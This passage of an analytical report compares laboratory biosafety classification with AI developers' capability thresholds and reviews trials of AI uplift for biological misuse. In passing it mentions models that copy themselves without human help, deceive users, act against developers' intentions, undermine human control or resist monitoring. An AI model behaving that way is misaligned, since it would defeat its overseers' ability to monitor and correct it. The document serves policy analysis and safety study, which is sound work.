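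WHO also considers research on an agent more dangerous in places where the disease does not normally occur, because people nearby are more likely to be susceptible if the agent escapes.

WHO uses a series of examples to show how much the procedure alone can change the result. The first five all involve a hypothetical agent that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to available treatments. "Initial risk" is the risk before any precautions, and "residual risk" is the risk that remains with them in place.

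| Work with the agent | Initial risk | Precautions | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR on a sputum sample after inactivation | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Examining a sputum smear under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing it on solid material to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened, such as a respirator | Low |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres to identify the strain | High | Heightened, such as a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
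| Growing more than 10 litres for an animal study using aerosols | High | Heightened, such as a cabinet and a respirator | Medium |

These ratings are judgements made to teach a method, not measured accident rates, but they show initial risk ranging from very low to high for the same agent. WHO's sixth example, an agent that has been eradicated worldwide, has a very high initial risk and requires maximum containment, partly because hardly anyone would be immune if it escaped.

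The precautions in the table come from the three tiers that replace the four levels. Core requirements are the basic practices, training and facilities for all laboratories, and WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work. A laboratory adds heightened control measures to match the particular danger, such as equipment to capture aerosols when a procedure produces them. Maximum containment measures are the strictest, and only a few laboratories in the world can provide them. Staff can also reduce the initial risk by changing the work, such as by using PCR instead of culture or switching to a weakened strain.

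### One virus and three kinds of test

WHO (2021) used COVID-19 to explain why it no longer relied on the "conventional equation" of risk group with biosafety level when it announced the fourth edition in January 2021. Laboratories worldwide were handling the same virus under very different precautions. Two weeks later, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2* set out precautions for three kinds of work.

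The first was the rapid antigen test, which detects viral proteins in a swab sample. Staff could perform it without a safety cabinet if the local risk assessment supported this. The room had to be well ventilated, and staff had to be trained, wear protective equipment and not be rushed. Handling the sample produces few aerosols, and the test does not involve growing the virus.

PCR required stricter containment, and WHO recommended measures similar to Biosafety Level 2. Staff had to begin processing the sample in a safety cabinet because the virus might still be infectious until the chemicals in common extraction kits inactivated it.

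Virus isolation, or growing live virus from a patient's sample, called for Level 3 precautions, including inward airflow, filters on recirculated air and a safety cabinet for all work with infectious material. A culture can contain far more live virus than the swab it came from, so an accident with it could expose someone to a much larger dose. The same sample could therefore pass through all three sets of precautions in a day.

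WHO later relaxed the requirement for growing the virus. Its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2024) recommended Level 2 or higher, depending on the risk assessment, but kept Level 3 for high concentrations or large volumes of newly worrying or poorly understood variants. WHO noted that vaccines against severe illness were now available, and asked for less stringent measures for widely circulating variants of limited virulence. The change partly reflects differences in the virus itself between 2020 and 2024. But WHO also advised particular care with strains that no longer circulate, so an unchanged frozen sample could come to need stricter handling because its strain had died out elsewhere.

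WHO guidance included the old terms "BSL-2" and "BSL-3" beside the new ones in 2021 and still did so in 2024, probably because many laboratories had been designed and described using those levels. The change from four levels to three tiers may have mattered less than the instruction to look at the procedure first.

### Group and level in American guidance

In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, lists agents by risk group in its guidelines for genetic research. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a separate manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with NIH, recommends containment for particular agents. NIH's guidelines also describe containment, but in a different part from the risk groups. In amendments to those guidelines, NIH (2024) calls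 assessing the risk of the agent itself "the first step" in deciding on containment.

A pathogen's risk group can differ from its recommended containment level, as it did for West Nile virus. *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), reports that NIH reclassified this virus and the related Saint Louis encephalitis virus into Risk Group 2 for consistency with the containment guidance in the BMBL, the government's biosafety manual. Until then, the risk group of each virus had not matched the precautions that the manual recommended. NIH changed the group to fit the precautions, whereas people who look up a pathogen's group to find its containment level usually assume that the precautions follow from the group. The revision made the documents more consistent, but it may also encourage readers to think that the two numbers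 ought to agree.

American advice on COVID-19 research also bases precautions on the activity. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* advises research laboratories to consider additional measures when they generate aerosols, modify the virus genetically or work with large volumes. University manuals also distinguish risk groups from biosafety levels. The University of Illinois tells its staff that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels, and that a risk assessment determines how closely the two correspond in a given case.

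### What fixed groups are still good for

Risk groups are still widely used. The *Risk Group Database* of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, collects classifications from many countries, including the United States. The *Biosafety Guidelines* (2018) from Qatar's Ministry of Public Health reproduce WHO's older tables of groups and levels. Kojima and colleagues wanted less emphasis on risk groups but accepted that they could be useful to national regulators. They asked governments that have written risk groups into law to update them periodically, so that an agent can change group when new evidence appears.

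Simplicity is a large part of the appeal. An inspector can look up an agent in a list and check whether the laboratory has the required equipment, and two inspectors will usually reach the same answer. A risk assessment requires judgement, so its result may vary with the person who makes it. This matters most in the laboratories WHO hoped to help. If poorly trained staff are the most common cause of accidents, relying on those same staff to assess the risk is an obvious weakness. WHO supplies templates and puts more emphasis on training, which should help, but a laboratory without experienced people may be safer with a list until it has some. According to the proposal in *Science*, WHO's earlier manuals were more prescriptive because local risk assessment was not yet a regular practice.

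A fixed group also sets a default containment level that a laboratory cannot easily lower. High containment is slow and expensive, so the people assessing an experiment may have an interest in finding that it needs less. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy that would replace its current guidelines, would let an institution's own biosafety committee lower containment for certain experiments at Level 2. The committee would need NIH's authorisation to go below the minimum for a Group 3 or Group 4 agent, unless NIH had already approved the change. It would have to submit its risk assessment and supporting evidence, such as data showing that the strain is weakened. NIH would also set the minimum level for new agents that have no group or recommended level in the BMBL, and the committee could not approve the research until NIH had done so.

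An agent's risk group is still the starting point for choosing precautions, and in some rules it sets a minimum, but it no longer decides them alone. By 2004, if not earlier, WHO did not intend it to. An AI developer could likewise grade a model by testing it, then set precautions for each use according to the tools, the users and the staff in charge. Whether a hazard grade alone should ever justify a restriction is also debated outside laboratories.

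In the United States, NIH has asked whether risk groups are still a useful baseline compared with the levels in the BMBL, particularly when researchers genetically modify an agent. The listed group describes the natural agent, and a modified one may behave differently. NIH's draft policy would also move the list of risk groups out of the policy itself and into supplementary material. NIH is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

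## Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks and law

The AI developer Anthropic (2023) adapted numbered safety levels from biology in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its precautions fell behind what the models could do. To determine which precautions were needed, it created AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

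### AI Safety Levels

A chess program or a language model from 2018 belonged at ASL-1, because it plainly posed no risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that did not yet add much to the risk, and Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model there. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for the second condition at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of test tasks. It left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to write tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

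Each level had one set of precautions for storing the model's weights and another for letting people use the model. Anthropic called the first set "containment", a term borrowed from laboratories. It likened the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It pointed out that this weakened the comparison with biosafety levels, the highest of which cover pathogens that already exist.

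The AI levels also carried over an ambiguity from biosafety levels. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" mainly meant a set of precautions, as a biosafety level does, but that it was convenient to call a model that needed them an "ASL-3 model". Laboratory staff had already used "BSL-3 pathogen" in the same way.

Under another footnote, a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic did not count information from other companies' language models, since each developer could then excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. Because they depended partly on outside conditions, the first ASLs were closer to pathogen risk groups, which also depend on local defences, than to chemical hazard classes.

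### Separating the model from the precautions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stopped using "ASL" for models. It used "ASL Standard" only for a group of precautions and introduced "Capability Threshold" for a stated level of model capability that requires extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, keeps this division. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must strengthen its precautions to meet the standard specified in the "Required Safeguards".

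The threshold corresponds to a pathogen's risk group, and the ASL Standard to a laboratory's containment level. The threshold's number need not match the standard's. For example, a model reaches the threshold AI R&D-4 if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company must then meet the ASL-3 standard for security, but not for deployment, and make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. The numbers do match for the threshold CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and requires both ASL-3 standards.

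After Anthropic separated its capability thresholds from the safeguards they required, it could revise one without the other. In May 2025, without changing which capabilities counted as dangerous, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against insiders with lasting access to the systems that process model weights.

Anthropic's scheme remained more rigid than WHO's current approach, in which a laboratory chooses precautions for each procedure. Passing a threshold triggered a fixed standard, whatever the customer wanted the model for. However, Anthropic could give vetted users a version with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as monitoring and secure access, gave equivalent assurance. This is a little like allowing well-trained staff to work with fewer physical barriers.

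The 2025 policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company ran a full assessment when a model had improved by about as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would produce, or when six months of better prompting, tools and similar techniques had accumulated. The assessors had to identify the likely threats, test the model, try to draw out its best performance and forecast how much further it might improve. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act "as though" the model had passed it.

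### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of capability the company tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development if the model reaches Critical.

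| Company and area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
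| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Anthropic (2025), CBRN weapons | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it | CBRN-4: substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme |
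| Anthropic (2025), AI research | AI R&D-4: fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates AI progress |

Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions, but Anthropic put a number on the last one. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, grew about 35-fold a year:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

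A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it caused two years of such growth, at 35-fold a year, in one year. That is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. This threshold is less precise than an LD50 limit because Anthropic describes the factor of 3 used to calculate it as an informal estimate. If the true factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold.

The two companies also disagree about which capabilities to grade. In 2025 OpenAI had two cyber thresholds, while Anthropic had none and only listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. OpenAI could therefore rate a model Critical for cyber capabilities that Anthropic would not grade at all, much as countries could classify the same chemical differently before the GHS.

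Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so this threshold measures risk as well as hazard. To apply it, an assessor has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, an estimate of a kind that a toxicologist never has to make when classifying a poison.

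### High-impact capabilities in EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) counts as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risk.

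This definition ranks models against each other and doesn't specify a harm. It also fails the duplicate test for intrinsic properties. A model could qualify this year, but an exact copy might not qualify in a few years because other models had improved. Under the GHS, a poison stays in its category even if chemists later discover much more toxic ones.

In practice, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. Officials can apply this threshold before anyone has tested the model, but models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. The provider may therefore argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate other models, based partly on how many users they have. For a chemical, the number of users would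 be a matter of exposure and would not affect its hazard class.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, treats such factors separately. The chapter on safety and security, from July 2025, distinguishes three sources of systemic risk:

- Capabilities are what a model can do, and they come closest to a chemical's hazard.
- Propensities are what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as deceiving its users. Chemicals have nothing comparable, since a powder does not try to get out of its drum.
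- Affordances are what people give the model access to and how they release it, including its tools, its users and the degree of human oversight. Most of these resemble exposure.

### How the AI schemes compare with the GHS

Like the GHS, all these schemes allow people to grade a hazard before it has harmed anyone. OpenAI's framework requires this for some risks, because evidence from experience would come only after a catastrophe. Toxicologists can poison rats and often have records of human poisonings, but AI testers cannot let a model cause a disaster to find out whether it can. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests as proxies, with expert assessments to check them.

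The company thresholds, like chemical hazard classes, mostly describe what happens when nothing fails. A model reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold by doing a task well. OpenAI considers failure when it chooses precautions, planning for both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The EU's code instead counts harmful propensities among the sources of risk.

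The companies also try to grade a model separately from its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available scaffold and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic tests models without their safety training because it assumes that users may get around that training or thieves may steal the weights. Always refusing dangerous requests therefore does not lower a model's grade, just as locking up a chemical does not change its hazard class.

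Safeguards in the wider world are harder to exclude from a model's grade. Anthropic's first policy measured danger against the resources available at the time, so a better search engine could make a model look less dangerous. From 2024 the company compared a model's CBRN help with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Fixing the year makes the thresholds more like intrinsic properties, because later changes in the world no longer affect the grade. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

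AI capability thresholds differ most from the GHS in their published criteria. Anyone with a valid rat study can check whether an LD50 is above or below 50 mg/kg, and every company uses the same limit. AI companies publish their thresholds, but outsiders often cannot tell what test result would cross one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, notes that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but it also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to make the final decision. Anthropic keeps a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities, which it treats as sensitive and plans to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

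AI companies have good reasons for keeping some details of their capability tests secret or not fixing them in advance. A detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker, whereas publishing the limits for acute toxicity doesn't help anyone poison people. Anthropic also dropped tests it had fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed often. But secrecy makes it harder to trust a company's classification of its own models. Chemical suppliers also classify their own products, but a competitor or inspector can repeat their reasoning from the same data and criteria. Someone who doubts an AI company's classification usually has to trust the company for part of the argument.

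### ChatGPT agent, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. The threshold required that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this, but made the designation because it could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that the company had announced a month before the release that its models were approaching High in biology.

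OpenAI first took the same kind of precaution with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, definitively designated Astra as Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level.

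OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

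These results are strong but do not match the threshold word for word. The first definition of Critical refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" well-defended critical systems, while the results that OpenAI described in detail mainly concern browsers and one operating system. The alternative definition, which covers new strategies for whole attacks, leaves more room for interpretation. OpenAI wrote that it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, so the Critical classification was a judgement about how far the results would extend to other systems. Toxicologists also extrapolate, from rats to people, but the GHS specifies which rat results lead to which category.

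OpenAI noted that the Astra results it showed came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, part of its programme for defensive security work, not from the default configuration. This was the right choice for grading a hazard, because the extra restrictions on the model most users get are safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that the company's framework required safeguards even for internal use of the model.

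OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical for Astra. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its controls, and it judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring among them.

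In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Under the policy the company rewrote earlier that year, CB-1 means significant help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 means help with novel ones.

The two parts of this designation need different evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having any ability it could not rule out, so inconclusive tests were enough to trigger the lower threshold. To keep a model below a higher threshold, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model lacked the ability, supported by serious attempts to elicit it. If the same standard applies to CB-2, a low test score is not enough, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit the ability. Novel weapons are even harder to assess, because testers can check a model's answers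 about known threats against established science but have no such reference for a weapon that does not exist.

### Precaution and incomplete data

An AI company that follows its own policy assigns the higher grade when a doubt is unresolved. The GHS does almost the opposite with missing data, leaving an unstudied chemical unclassified. WHO's Level 2 minimum for poorly understood samples is a better comparison.

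However, the companies had plenty of test results for all three AI models but could not be sure what the results implied about real attacks. The GHS can express this kind of doubt for some hazards. For example, it separates presumed from suspected carcinogens by the strength of the evidence, so the label shows both the hazard and roughly how sure the classifier was.

OpenAI's scale does not record confidence in this way. A model that might help a novice and one that certainly can are both rated High, and a reader has to find the accompanying statement to tell them apart. If a company rates a model High as a precaution and its successor definitely has the ability, the rating stays the same, which could hide how much clearer the danger has become. Anthropic expected there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule the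 risk out.

A separate label for suspected capabilities would fix this without weakening the precautions. The company could apply the same safeguards to suspected and confirmed capabilities, and change a model's label as evidence came in. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its wording for Astra, which went from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation in 25 days. Precaution does have drawbacks, though. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

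### Proposals from late 2026

The main changes in the last months of 2026 were proposals and internal procedures. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage of development, with a safety review before the next. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had already found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

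To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece that came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower values. Like the EU's compute limit, perplexity reflects general ability and isn't directly tied to a particular harm. A company could use it to decide when to examine a model more closely, but would still need other tests to tell whether the danger lay in biology, cyberattacks or something else.

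Using a single number would also seem to bring AI closer to the LD50. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own models' progress on the measure, but outsiders cannot verify the values because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

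## How much an AI model adds to what its user can already do

Perplexity is a property of a model alone, but most companies' thresholds for biological weapons concern a person using a model. To apply these thresholds, a company has to judge the model's uplift, which is how much better the same person can do with the model than without it. What the person could do without the model is the baseline.

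In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compared the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that all six used some version of the same test: whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to acquire, make or use a biological threat, "compared to other available resources".

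Those resources include the user's own skill, other software, published information, and the materials and equipment the work needs. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno compares them to a ladder that each person has already partly built. An established laboratory starts with trained staff, equipment and money, while a novice starts with almost nothing. A model can add rungs such as explanations and troubleshooting, but it cannot supply biological materials or enriched uranium. The same model may therefore bring a well-equipped team within reach of a weapon but leave a novice far from one.

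Microsoft's thresholds took the user's skill into account. As of May 2025, its framework rated meaningful help with a known weapon as High if the user had a medium level of skill, such as a science education, and as Critical if the model significantly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill. The Forum warns that information alone may not enable anyone to overcome the physical obstacles, so it recommends using the common threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

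### Ratios and percentage points

Companies describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves what these words mean. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a model improves two groups' success rates at some harmful task as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Users | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
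|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 percentage points |
| Trained biologists | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 percentage points |

The model triples the novices' success rate but raises the biologists' by only half. Yet the biologists gain ten times as many percentage points. The harm that follows also depends on how many people try:

extra successes = number of people who try × difference in success rate

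If 1,000 novices and 50 biologists tried the task, the model would add 20 successes among the novices and 10 among the biologists. If equal numbers tried, it would add ten times as many successes among the biologists as among the novices. A trial can measure the success rates, but not how many people would attempt the task outside the trial.

Researchers sometimes report uplift as an odds ratio, which can sound more dramatic than a comparison of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 34 per cent with the model, or 3.4 times the baseline. If 40 per cent had succeeded, it would mean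 about 76 per cent, or 1.9 times the baseline. Without the baseline, a reader cannot tell how many more people succeeded.

### When a rival model appears

The baseline can also change after a company has tested its model. Suppose novices have these success rates (again invented) with different tools:

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and model A | 30% |
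| Internet and model B | 28% |
| Internet and both models | 30% |

When model A comes out, it raises its users' success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, an uplift of 20 percentage points. A year later, another company releases model B, which lets people without A reach 28 per cent. A now adds only 2 points, although its weights haven't changed. An exact copy of A in a world without B would still add 20. Uplift over whatever is currently available therefore fails the duplicate test, just as a key no longer opens a door after the owner changes the lock.

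Together, the two models have tripled the success rate. Yet each company can now correctly claim that withdrawing its own model would make little difference, because the rate would still be 28 per cent without A and 30 per cent without B.

A related problem is that as everyone's tools improve, each new model may appear to add little, even while its absolute capabilities become dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI avoid it by using fixed baseline years, but Amazon and Meta compared their models with what was publicly available at the time. The Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question, because a fixed year may become less useful as the wider risks change.

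The conditions of a fixed year are also hard to reproduce in an experiment, because researchers cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023. They approximate it by blocking the comparison group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Those volunteers can still read web pages published since then, some of which people may have written with AI.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

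*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of uplift in this kind of laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

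The volunteers had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many volunteers completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is very weak evidence because so few people succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

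The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, much higher than the actual rates. They later calculated that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

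Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a probability of about 86 per cent that it improved success at all. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62, more than double. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

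There were other signs of modest help. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on all but one step.

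The volunteers did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial leaves out obstacles a real attacker would face. But it used models from mid-2025, and the volunteers were beginners in biology, many of them also inexperienced at getting useful answers from AI. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

In an earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave novices either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone, and observed them as they attempted a common but complex laboratory procedure. The study had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

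### Trials on paper and at a computer

Studies without laboratory work have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written questions and computer tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

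The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices' results therefore understated what the models could do, because some of that ability was lost when a person had to ask the right questions and choose among the answers.

Anthropic ran its own trial on Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the April 2026 system card, which reports the model's test results. It gave biologists with PhDs, but no experience in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

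| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview with tools, working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the group using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures notable.

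The biologists made more critical errors with Opus 4.6 than an earlier group made with the older Opus 4.5. This may be chance, since the groups were small, or it may be because the earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The scores also measure the quality of a document, so they do not translate directly into a success rate. A protocol with four critical errors is better than one with six, but it would still fail if followed as written. The score is therefore useful as an early warning, because it can improve long before anyone succeeds.

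Newer trials have tested more capable models, but with few people. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists could use the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic also formed five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced AI user. These teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning a biological attack, though every plan had critical gaps.

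Another exercise for Mythos 5 had a beneficial purpose, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an AI expert. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all the specialists' teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not show whether the specialists would have won without it. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but the time without AI was not measured.

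*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests on a later model, accepts the company's conclusion that this model probably did not reach the threshold for help with novel weapons. But it objects that the conclusion depended heavily on subjective judgements by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also calls for an independent assessment, since outsiders could not see all the evidence.

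### Why the results disagree

Someone who has never done this kind of laboratory work can follow a correct protocol and still fail because they lack what biologists call tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination or recognise unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do.

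Novices may also be poor judges of the advice they get. A beginner may order the wrong material on a model's recommendation and lose a week, when an expert would have noticed the mistake. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Even a large improvement in knowledge can be hard to detect when the practical work is difficult. Suppose a project has two steps that depend on information and one that depends on manual skill. Internet users succeed at each information step half the time and at the manual step one time in ten. A model raises success at the information steps to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the manual one:

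- without the model: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 per cent
- with the model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 per cent

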